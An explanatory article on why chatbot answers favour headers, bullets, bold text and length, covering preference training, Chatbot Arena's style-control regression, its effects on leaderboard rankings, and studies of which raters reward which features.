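# Chatbot formatting and length as raters' standard of a good answer

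## What are the chatbot conventions, and what could explain raters' taste for them?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. Their house style is a long answer with headers, bullet lists, some bold phrases and a closing summary that is often cautious. Raters, the people who compare or score chatbot answers, often vote for most of these features. Developers use these votes to rank and train assistants, so it is hard to tell whether raters wanted the style from the start or learned to expect it from the assistants.

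The visible formatting in chatbot answers relies on Markdown, a plain-text notation that John Gruber published in 2004 with help from Aaron Swartz. A pound sign at the start of a line marks a header, a hyphen marks a list item, and two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold. Chat interfaces hide these symbols and display the formatted text. Freeburg (2026) recounts in *The Last Fingerprint* that GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit all adopted Markdown. Text from such sites makes up a good deal of language models' training data.

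Here is a short factual answer in two plain sentences:

> Water boils at about 95°C in Denver, not 100°C, because air pressure is lower at high altitude. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook there.

And here is the same answer in the house style:

> #### Cooking pasta in Denver
>
> Pasta takes longer to cook in Denver, and the reason is the **boiling point** of water:
>
> - **Air pressure:** lower at high altitude
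> - **Boiling point:** about 95°C in Denver, not 100°C
> - **Effect on pasta:** a longer cooking time
>
> **In summary,** lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature, so pasta will generally need more time in Denver, though results may vary.

The second version replaces running prose with bullets and adds a header, a lead-in sentence, bold labels, a summary that repeats the bullets, and two hedges ("generally" and "results may vary"). It is 66 words long, compared with 24 for the first, but contains no additional facts about water or pasta.

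Answers in real use rarely differ only in format or length. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts two replies to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence of the kind an early model gave. The other has a title, numbered steps for tonight, bullets for daily habits, a rule in bold and a closing suggestion to see a clinician. The long reply also contains more advice, such as morning light and a fixed wake time, so a rater may pick it for the advice. Length bias refers only to preferring a longer answer when its extra content does not justify the preference.

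### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, which continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then a jumble of executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, returned two short sentences with George W. Bush's name and dates in office. Its answer had no header or bullets, so the later stages do not produce the house style in every answer.

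Next the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers. The classic case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and had them write the kind of answer the model should give. The training set for this stage held about 13,000 prompts. The model learned to imitate whatever layout the contractors used.

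The third stage is collecting preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater chose. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

From the pairs the developer fits a reward model, a second model that scores any answer as raters would. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to votes:

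P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula gives A about a 73% chance of winning the vote. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference.

Fitting works backward from the votes. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make those votes as probable as possible. If raters chose the bulleted pasta answer 57 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be ln(57/43), or about 0.28. That number doesn't show why raters chose the answer. One rater may have found bullets easier to scan, another may have taken them as a sign of effort, and a third may have followed an instruction to reward structure, but their votes are recorded the same way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*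 (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a related weakness. The formula assumes a single scale of quality, but annotators differ, and pairwise votes alone cannot show how many kinds of annotator there are. What developers call "raters' preference" therefore combines different raters' standards and reasons.

Preference training, the last of the classic stages, makes the model more likely to give answers that raters or a reward model favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparison pairs. At this stage, a slight preference in the pairs can become a strong habit in the model. Developers can also repeat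 the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the latest model's answers and training again, as Ouyang and colleagues describe. Raters in later rounds can then choose only among answers from a model that earlier rounds have already shaped.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert treats this as a separate stage from preference training, which he describes as largely about style. When a program checks the answer, raters' taste in layout does not directly affect the reward.

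### Who the raters are, and how a blind vote works

Some raters are paid. In a May 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said it was fair to picture the company's raters as people who do remote odd jobs through platforms such as Upwork. He said the group was international, with raters on science and mathematics tasks more likely to live in India or other lower- and middle-income countries, and those on English writing tending to live in the United States. Paid raters usually work from written guidelines, so their votes reflect their employer's taste as well as their own.

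Volunteers are the other large group, and most of the public evidence comes from them. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a website where anyone could compare models. The site drew 4,700 valid votes in about a week, and by January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 from about 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It gives voters no grading rubric, because its operators thought a consistent one would be unworkable across so many people. Chiang and colleagues then apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, giving each model a single score, whereas a reward model scores each answer.

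Hiding the names removes brand loyalty as a reason for a vote. It does nothing to hide the formatting, which the voter sees before reading a word. (The Arena's operators later tried to subtract its estimated effect from the scores, an adjustment they call style control.)

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of its votes and found that answers with more bold text, headers and list items won more often. Bold text had the strongest link. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which model wrote each answer and for its other formatting. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that is equivalent to a 54% chance of winning instead of 50%. This is only an association, because the bold text wasn't assigned at random. Zilinskas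 and colleagues also warn that length, which tends to accompany formatting, may reflect real completeness.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of model judges (language models that stand in for human raters), includes a small but tighter comparison, which pairs Markdown answers with plain-text counterparts. Two people compared 30 pairs and chose the Markdown answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Even if we treat the verdicts as independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, so the test cannot rule out indifference. Four of the five model judges picked Markdown almost every time on the same pairs. A developer who replaced people with those judges would be training on a much stronger preference for Markdown than these two people showed.

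### The rival explanations

Patel asked Schulman why all chatbots seemed to talk the same way. Schulman offered several explanations and said it was unclear how much of the similarity came from quirks of the training process and how much from what people actually want.

One of his answers was that people like bullet points and structured responses, and often like the "big info dumps" too. On this view, raters had the taste before any chatbot existed, and developers' training only made chatbots match it. If so, people who have hardly used a chatbot should favour the same features, even when two answers have identical content. Such people may still have learned the taste elsewhere, for example from years of reading formatted answers on Reddit or Stack Overflow, so their preference would show only that it did not come from chatbots.

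A second explanation is that models may pick up the habit from the text they are first trained on. Freeburg had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, write ten essays, and counted 28 headers, bullets, bold phrases and numbered items. The version that had gone through the later training stages produced 5. So in this model the habit existed before any rater had voted on its answers, and later training reduced it. Ten essays from one small model are thin evidence, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and preference training. Freeburg's broader account is that the tendency comes from web text and human feedback then strengthens or weakens it. Freeburg concedes that this is hard to test because it fits either result.

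If training produced the style, assistants' answers should be longer or more heavily formatted than raters ask for, or should contain features that raters do not reward at all. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes, which looks like an example of this excess. But the researchers judged those answers to be mistakes, and the contractors may have liked them well enough.

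Schulman's account of length partly fits both of these explanations. He told Patel that raters tended to judge one message at a time rather than a whole conversation. Seen alone, a short reply that invites a follow-up question looks less complete than one that covers every possibility. The rater really does prefer the long answer in that setting, but might prefer the short one in a conversation, where asking for more takes a few seconds. To decide whether to count this preference as human taste or as an artefact of training, a developer could change the rating task and check whether the preference persists.

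The third possibility is a loop, in which assistants shape raters' expectations and raters' votes then shape the next assistants. Schulman noticed himself using "delve", a word chatbots were notorious for, and wondered whether he had picked it up from the model. If there is a loop, heavy users should judge differently from light users, and the same people should judge differently after months of use. Exposure could strengthen or weaken their taste for the conventions, since people also tire of things. Schulman also mentioned that hired labellers may paste the task into their favourite chatbot and hand in its output. That would pass the style from one assistant to the next without changing anyone's taste, so evidence that styles spread between assistants doesn't show that raters have changed.

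A simpler possible explanation is that developers chose the style. They write the guidelines for annotators, which can set how much formatting counts, and they commission or approve the example answers. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) told annotators that headings, bullet lists and bold text "should not influence your assessment". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let annotators weigh length and formatting only when two answers tied on correctness and on how they handled the context provided. A company could instead tell its annotators to reward clear structure, and the resulting votes would look like a taste for headers. If developers chose the style, it should follow their written policy and change when the policy changes, even if the raters stay the same.

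Published policies on formatting and length are mixed. OpenAI (2025) makes Markdown the default output format in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, but also tells them to use formatting "judiciously". It gives reasons for both longer and shorter answers and discourages excessive hedging. Anthropic discourages the chatbot conventions more strongly. *System prompts*, its public collection of the standing instructions placed before each conversation with Claude, includes an instruction to use the minimum formatting that keeps an answer clear. The prompt for its Fable 5.0 model, quoted in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026), permits lists only when the user asks for them or the content is complicated enough. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Anthropic added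 a request for brief answers with brief caveats for Fable 5.1.

Such instructions work, at least for formatting. Freeburg asked twelve models for essays, then repeated the request with a sentence ruling out Markdown. Ten of the twelve used Markdown in the first round. With the added sentence, nine of those ten dropped it entirely, and Claude Haiku 3.5 went from about five Markdown features per 1,000 words to about one. Developers can therefore usually switch off this default with a line of text, so leaving it on is to some extent a choice.

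Still, a company has little reason to warn a model against over-formatting unless the trained model over-formats by the company's own standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour the Spec does not want. If a developer has asked for brevity and the model still answers a simple question with headers and a summary, training or raters' votes are a better explanation than developer choice. The same answer is not evidence about raters if the developer asked for headers.

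## How does Chatbot Arena separate style from substance?

In August 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered the better model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published that month, attributed part of this result to length and formatting. The post introduced style control, a way to estimate how much these features contribute to a model's score.

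LMSYS illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. Model A writes good code and accurate answers but keeps them short. Model B is less accurate but writes long, attractively formatted answers. If voters split evenly between the two, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, and readers of the leaderboard can't tell that voters liked them for different reasons.

### Adding style to the regression

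LMSYS calculates ordinary Arena scores with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several inputs affect the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote is one row of data, with an input of +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost. Each model's score is the coefficient the regression finds for it.

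Style control adds four inputs to each row. They compare the two answers on length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and on their numbers of list items, headers and bold phrases. With answer A on the left, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + c₁ × length gap + c₂ × list gap + c₃ × header gap + c₄ × bold gap)

The regression estimates the model scores and the four style coefficients together. This is possible because the same model does not always write the longer answer. If two models are compared in 1,000 battles and each wins more often when its own answer is longer, the length coefficient is positive. Each model's score then reflects how well it does apart from that advantage.

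LMSYS does not use the raw difference in length. It divides the difference by the total:

gap = (A − B) / (A + B)

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the gap is −20/1,020, or about −0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is −20/60, or about −0.33. The same 20-token difference therefore counts about 17 times as much between the short answers, which makes sense because one is twice as long as the other, while the two long answers are nearly equal in length.

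When only one of two answers has headers, the same formula gives it the maximum score of 1, however many headers it has. One header against none scores (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, and twelve against none also scores 1. In the pasta example from the previous section, the house-style version would score 1 each for headers, list items and bold text, but only 0.47 for length (counting words instead of tokens).

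### How big is the effect?

The formula in the post applies a function called "normalize" to each gap without defining it, so the post leaves unclear what one unit of a gap means. *RSI Arena* (2026), a later voting project that copies the method, reprints LMSYS's coefficients beside its own and explains that each multiplies a standardised gap. *MedArena* (2026), where clinicians compare answers to medical questions, also divides each difference by the sum and then standardises it. One unit is therefore one standard deviation, a typical size for the gap across all battles.

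The table shows LMSYS's coefficients from two versions of the regression, one with all four style inputs and one with only the three formatting inputs. Each win chance is calculated from a feature's coefficient and applies to an answer that leads by one standard deviation on that feature and is otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four inputs | Win chance | Coefficient, formatting only | Win chance |
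| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – | – |
| List items | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 | 52.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 | 51.1% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 | 51.4% |

The 56% figure comes from applying the ordinary sigmoid function in LMSYS's formula to 0.249. Leaderboard scores are on a different scale. Arena, as the site is now called, multiplies the model coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. These scores work in powers of ten, so a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, according to *RSI Arena*. A reader who multiplied 0.249 by 400 would get about 100 points, and so wrongly get 64% for length, when one standard deviation of length is worth about 43 points.

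If voters would like two models equally when their answers were equally long, but one model usually writes a standard deviation more than the other, the wordier model would win about 56% of their battles and score about 43 points higher in the ordinary ranking. Style control would attribute those points to length and give the models equal scores.

Length is the dominant feature. An answer that led by one standard deviation on all three formatting features would have only about a 52% chance of winning if the regression accounts for length, compared with 55% if it doesn't. About two-thirds of the apparent effect of formatting disappears when LMSYS adds length. Heavily formatted answers also tend to be long, so without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients include part of the effect of length.

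These effects are not the same size on every site. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. LMSYS's coefficients imply an increase of about 6% when controlling only for formatting, and about 2% when also controlling for length. The two sites had different voters, languages and models, any of which could explain the difference.

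### What style control did to the rankings

Although the coefficients were modest, controlling for style moved some models a long way on the leaderboard. The next table shows selected models from LMSYS's overall ranking with no controls and with controls for length, for formatting and for both.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
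| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models were initially tied for sixth. With both controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 4th, GPT-4o-mini fell to 11th and Grok-2-mini fell to 18th. Style therefore explains much of the original puzzle, as far as the regression can isolate its effect.

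Rank changes can exaggerate the size of the effect. Models share a rank on the Arena when the confidence intervals around their scores overlap. Many models are therefore bunched together, and a small change in score can move one past several others. The top model in the table did not change rank.

Length and formatting can affect a model's rank quite differently. Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus by only two places, while controlling for formatting raised it by eight. This suggests that its sparse formatting had lost it more votes than its short answers had. With both controls it ranked 10th, because some of the effect attributed to formatting in the formatting-only regression was then attributed to length.

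LMSYS reports that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it ranked 6th overall both before and after the full control. On hard prompts it rose only from 4th to 3rd. The larger overall shifts also appeared on hard prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th. So easy questions, where a voter might have little besides layout to judge by, do not explain the whole pattern.

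### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, the Arena team tested whether a cheerful tone also won votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and a five-step tone scale to the regression. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label the chatbot's tone in each conversation, from "very negative" to "very positive", while ignoring the user's messages.

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The formatting coefficients were again small: 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026. The coefficient for emoji was practically zero, at −0.004, so a positive tone seems to have helped a little while emoji did not.

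In the regression, every tone coefficient is less than a fifth the size of the one for length. Tone looks much more important in the raw votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these win rates also reflect everything else that differed between the answers, such as their length and which model wrote them.

Raters generally liked warmth, but very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that these answers went to users who had asked for them, for example with "Roast me", in which case the rude answer followed the instruction. A tone label assigned without considering the user's message cannot capture this. The same problem applies to length, since a long answer is a fault if the user asked for one sentence but not if they asked for a detailed plan.

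When Chen and colleagues controlled for tone as well as style, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell. (Arena had said that Meta customised that version "to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted.)

### From an option to the default

When LMSYS introduced style control, the ordinary ranking remained the main one. The style-controlled ranking became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*, and was still the default in October 2026. The site has moved from LMSYS to its own company, Arena, formerly called LMArena. Under its earlier name, the company released the code that produces its leaderboards as a package named Arena-Rank, which includes the extended Bradley-Terry formula for style-controlled rankings. In 2026, Arena's *FAQ* still gives the ease of adding features such as style control as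 one reason for using Bradley-Terry.

Arena does not apply style control everywhere. On 26 August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the leaderboard for models with web search would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. The company had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study the difference first. This is a reason to doubt that one length coefficient suits every kind of question. Adjustments of this kind also matter less in *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers choose between code completions, than in chat. Controlling for a completion's length and the time it took barely changed the broad tiers of models.

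Arena has since used the same technique to correct for biases other than style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into blind comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns. When these votes began to count towards the rankings in May 2026, Arena added an input to the regression for each bias.

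Correcting for length is harder to justify than correcting for which side of the screen an answer appears on, because making an answer much longer usually changes what it contains, while moving it does not.

### A second leaderboard finds a taste for slow answers

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, started a rival leaderboard in 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which registered users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally offers them a comparison between that model and a randomly chosen opponent, with both names hidden. Users can decline before they see the answers. If they accept, they choose one answer or mark both as good or both as bad, and the conversation continues from the winner.

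People vote during conversations they were already having. About 60% of participants took part in three or fewer comparisons, so the results do not depend on a small group of enthusiasts. Most prompts are conversational tasks, and about 12% are coding.

Even in this more natural setting, longer answers won far more often. An answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The two figures do not add up to 100% because some votes are ties. In English, 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, so the answers being compared differ greatly in length. These raw win rates also mix the effect of length with the quality of the models that tend to write longer answers.

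Scale AI then fitted its own style-controlled regression. It used the difference in token count instead of LMSYS's ratio, so a 20-token gap counts the same between short answers as between long ones. It combined all types of Markdown into one count. It also added the difference in loading time and an input for which model the user had already been talking to.

Votes went up with length, formatting and, surprisingly, loading time. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but it acknowledges that something it did not measure could explain the link with loading time.

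Each control moved different models, as a selection from Scale AI's ranking shows:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ranking without controls, but applying all three controls put GPT-5 Chat first. The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average and lost the most from the length control.

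When Scale AI called OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's API, the models did not consistently format their answers in Markdown. Scale AI showed users the text as it arrived, and both models ranked low. Controlling for Markdown raised o3 from 9th to 5th and raised o4-mini's score but not its rank. The models may have lost votes because of a technical default rather than the content of their answers, which makes them a good argument for style control. However, Scale AI did not test this by showing users the same answers with formatting.

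Controlling for loading time is harder to defend. Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) works through a problem before it answers, so it takes longer than Claude Opus 4.1. With the loading-time control, it fell from 2nd to 7th. Yet Scale AI also found that extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts. If a model takes longer because it is working out a better answer, controlling for loading time can remove credit for the improvement, along with any credit raters gave it just for being slow.

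*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), another analysis of Arena votes, compared models with similar scores on standard tests and found that voters liked reasoning models slightly less. Caoui, an economist, attributes this to their slowness, whereas Scale AI found a preference for slow answers. The two studies used different sites, and Caoui compared types of model while Scale AI measured waiting time directly. Neither Caoui nor Scale AI delayed some answers at random, which would have been a direct test.

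### Why a control may remove quality

The main objection to style control is that long answers may win because they are better. LMSYS raises it in the original post, using the example of a reasoning question. A model that sets out its steps before the result will write a longer answer and is more likely to be right, so voters may prefer that answer without caring about its length.

A simplified formula shows why more votes of the same kind would not settle the matter. Suppose that the number inside the sigmoid function, which determines the chance of winning, is really:

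score gap + b × length gap + q × content gap

The Arena's regression has an input for length but none for content. If an answer one standard deviation longer also tends to have r standard deviations more content, the length coefficient will be roughly b + q × r, where b is the effect of length itself on votes and q is the value voters place on useful content beyond what each model usually provides.

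The regression would give about the same coefficient in two extreme cases, close to the 0.249 that LMSYS found. In one, voters are impressed by length itself, so b is 0.25, and the extra words contain nothing of value. In the other, voters do not care about length, so b is 0, but q and r are both 0.5 and their product is 0.25. Style control removes a bias in the first case, but in the second it penalises models for telling people useful things.

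The truth is probably somewhere in between, and then both rankings are wrong in opposite directions. The ordinary ranking gives a wordy model full credit for its length, including any padding. The style-controlled ranking gives it no credit for length, even where the extra words help. As far as length is concerned, a fair score for a model like Grok-2-mini would probably lie between its ordinary score and its style-controlled one. (This assumes that voters do not actively dislike padding. If they do, b is negative, and useful content must be worth more than the coefficient suggests.)

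Liu (2026) tried to test the objection using about 98,000 Arena votes. Liu used a regression to predict the winner from eleven features of the text, such as word count, bold text and number of paragraphs, without information about which models wrote the answers. The regression rated a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor.

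Liu then looked only at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. If long answers win mostly because better models write more, length should matter much less in these battles. The coefficient for word count did fall, by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14. But when Liu again compared randomly chosen wins with randomly chosen losses, predictions based on all the style features still scored the win higher 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for predictions based on the models' overall win rates. Liu concludes that style has an influence of its own, and that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

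The drop in the length coefficient is the more informative result because it shows how far length can stand in for a model's general quality when a regression leaves that quality out. The Arena's own regression already gives each model a score, which avoids much of this problem. The conclusion about formatting is too strong. Two models that are equally good on average can still differ on a particular question, and the one with more knowledge of the topic may produce more paragraphs, so matching models by strength does not match their answers by content. The style features also separate wins from losses only weakly in close contests, since 58.5% on this measure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

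There is also disagreement about whether style should count as a bias. Caoui treats formatting, tone and readability as product features that users may reasonably value. In Caoui's analysis of Arena votes, bold text, tables and lists added the most value when people were looking for information or practical guidance. Caoui estimates that improvements in tone, readability, formatting and similar features produced 44–47% of users' gain from new models for practical guidance between 2024 and 2025, while greater intelligence produced 71% of the gain for coding. A numbered list can help someone following a repair guide find the next step faster, and a ranking that subtracts the effect of lists leaves out that benefit.

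The analysis shows that the value of formatting varies with the question, but style control subtracts the same average effect from every vote within a leaderboard. It can therefore correct too much where structure helps and too little where structure is decoration. Votes are recorded without reasons, so the analysis does not show that every vote for formatting was a considered judgement.

The controlled scores still reflect some style. The standard control has no input for tables, clear wording or a confident tone, so any votes these features win stay in the model's score. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading their own controlled scores as pure skill. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which describes a method for building automatic tests from Arena prompts, explains style control as an estimate of what voters would prefer if every model had the same style.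 The regression estimates this from answers in which style and content varied together. Measuring it directly would require giving the models the same style and asking people to vote again.

In August 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but its extension to tone in April 2025 was still observational. A formatting trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could show some voters an answer with headers and bullets and others the same answer in plain paragraphs, paired with the same rival each time. Any difference in win rates would come from the layout. *Judging the Judges* made a similar comparison, but with only 30 pairs and two people. Length is harder to test because someone has to decide which sentences can be cut without making the answer less useful, and voters may disagree.

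## Which raters favour which features?

LMSYS's coefficients are averages over all voters and prompts on one website. A small coefficient for headers can mean that most voters like them slightly, or that many like them and nearly as many dislike them. Telling these cases apart requires datasets from different groups of raters, or records of who voted and what they voted on.

### Finding features without choosing them first

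Style control uses features chosen in advance, whereas *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) derives features from the answers themselves. It analyses seven datasets of preference pairs, including Arena votes, in three steps.

They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 features, 4 on average. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it, negative if answer B does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ much in that respect.

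Second, a language model read five pairs with high values on a feature and wrote a short phrase describing how the answers differed, such as "uses Markdown-style formatting: headings, lists, bold". Another model then used the phrase to label 300 new pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if those labels correlated with the feature's values.

Third, they ran a logistic regression of raters' choices on one feature at a time, controlling only for the difference in word count. For each feature they report a change in win rate, which is the difference, at equal length, between the win rate of answers that have more of the feature than their rival and that of answers that have less. A change of 19 points means winning about 60% of the time instead of about 40%.

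Some annotators in one dataset had explained their choices in writing, so the features could be checked against their explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. One annotator had picked a cycling itinerary because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned".

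The table gives the main formatting results. The last column converts each change in win rate into the chance that an answer with the feature beats one without it.

| Dataset | Feature | Pairs that differ on it | Change in win rate | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | 45% | +19 points | 60% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | 16% | −48 points | 26% |
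| Community Alignment | Prose without an outline or letter template | 10% | −35 points | 33% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Continuous prose without numbered lists | 7% | −12 points | 44% |
| PRISM | One general answer without lists or steps | 16% | +5 points | 53% |

Arena voters and Community Alignment annotators both favour structure, and the annotators do so far more strongly. In PRISM, the estimate is slightly in favour of answers without lists. The instructions can't explain the difference between PRISM and Community Alignment, because both sets of annotators were told to start conversations about values. The questions and answers might explain it, since PRISM annotators often raised subjects such as abortion and religion, and 21 different models replied.

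Some datasets cannot show whether raters like formatting, because votes between answers with the same layout don't measure it. Movva and colleagues could describe 24 features in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and none concerns lists or headings. Preferences about tone also vary by dataset. Reddit users and Arena voters tend to reward jokes, while HH-RLHF annotators mark them down.

### Why the effect looks larger than Arena's own

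LMSYS estimates that an answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival on headers, lists and bold text together wins only about 52% of the time after a regression adjusts for length. The 60% in the table comes from the same site and is also adjusted for length.

Part of the gap comes from what each number measures. LMSYS's regression uses every vote, including those between answers with similar layouts, while the 60% describes only the 45% of pairs in which Markdown is one of the main differences. The quoted 19 points are also the full difference between having less Markdown and having more. Measured the same way, LMSYS's 52% is a difference of about 4 points. A feature learned from embeddings also combines headings, lists and bold text with anything that tends to accompany them, such as a better-organised explanation.

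The prompts also differ because Movva and colleagues removed those with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, while LMSYS kept them. Layout is less likely to decide the vote when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

The most serious difference is that LMSYS gives each model its own score and Movva and colleagues do not. If stronger models also use more Markdown, a regression without those scores attributes to Markdown some of the votes that the models won by being better. Liu's comparison of evenly matched models suggested that the estimated effect of length is inflated in the same way.

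This objection does not apply to Community Alignment, where a single model wrote all four answers to each prompt, so the 48 points must have another source. The dataset's creators asked the model for answers with "diverse values", so the prose answers may also have been more reflective and less practical. Answers that offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of concrete details had a win rate 25 points lower. Even so, the dataset's ten strongest features all still predicted votes when the researchers put them into one regression, so the preference for lists is not just a by-product of the other nine.

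Caoui's demand study uses the same two releases of Arena votes but holds model identity constant by including a separate term for each major model's average quality. In the simplest version, a lead of one standard deviation has a coefficient of 0.091 for bold text, 0.047 for bullets, 0.032 for numbered items and −0.003 for headers. These leads are large, at about 26 bold passages, 22 bullets, 9 numbered items and 7 headers. An answer with all four leads would win about 54% of decided votes against an otherwise equal answer of the same length. Having a table, which Caoui counts separately, would give an answer a 57% chance of winning.

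The drop from 60% to 54% fits the suspicion that strong models inflate the first figure, but the studies differ in other ways. Caoui keeps the coding and mathematics questions. In the model, the fiftieth bold phrase also adds as much as the first, which understates the effect of formatting if voters mainly care whether an answer has any visible structure. The figure for the step from plain text to moderate formatting is probably between 54% and 60%.

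### How often answers differ and how much raters care

A feature can matter in a dataset because raters feel strongly about it or because answers often differ on it. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measure the two separately. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each pair and judge which answer had more of each of 40 traits, or whether the trait did not apply. From these labels they calculate:

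relevance = pairs that differ on the trait / all pairs

kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

strength = kappa × relevance

Agreement is the share of pairs in which raters chose the answer with more of the trait, counting only pairs whose answers differ in it. Kappa is 0 if they did so half the time and 1 if they always did.

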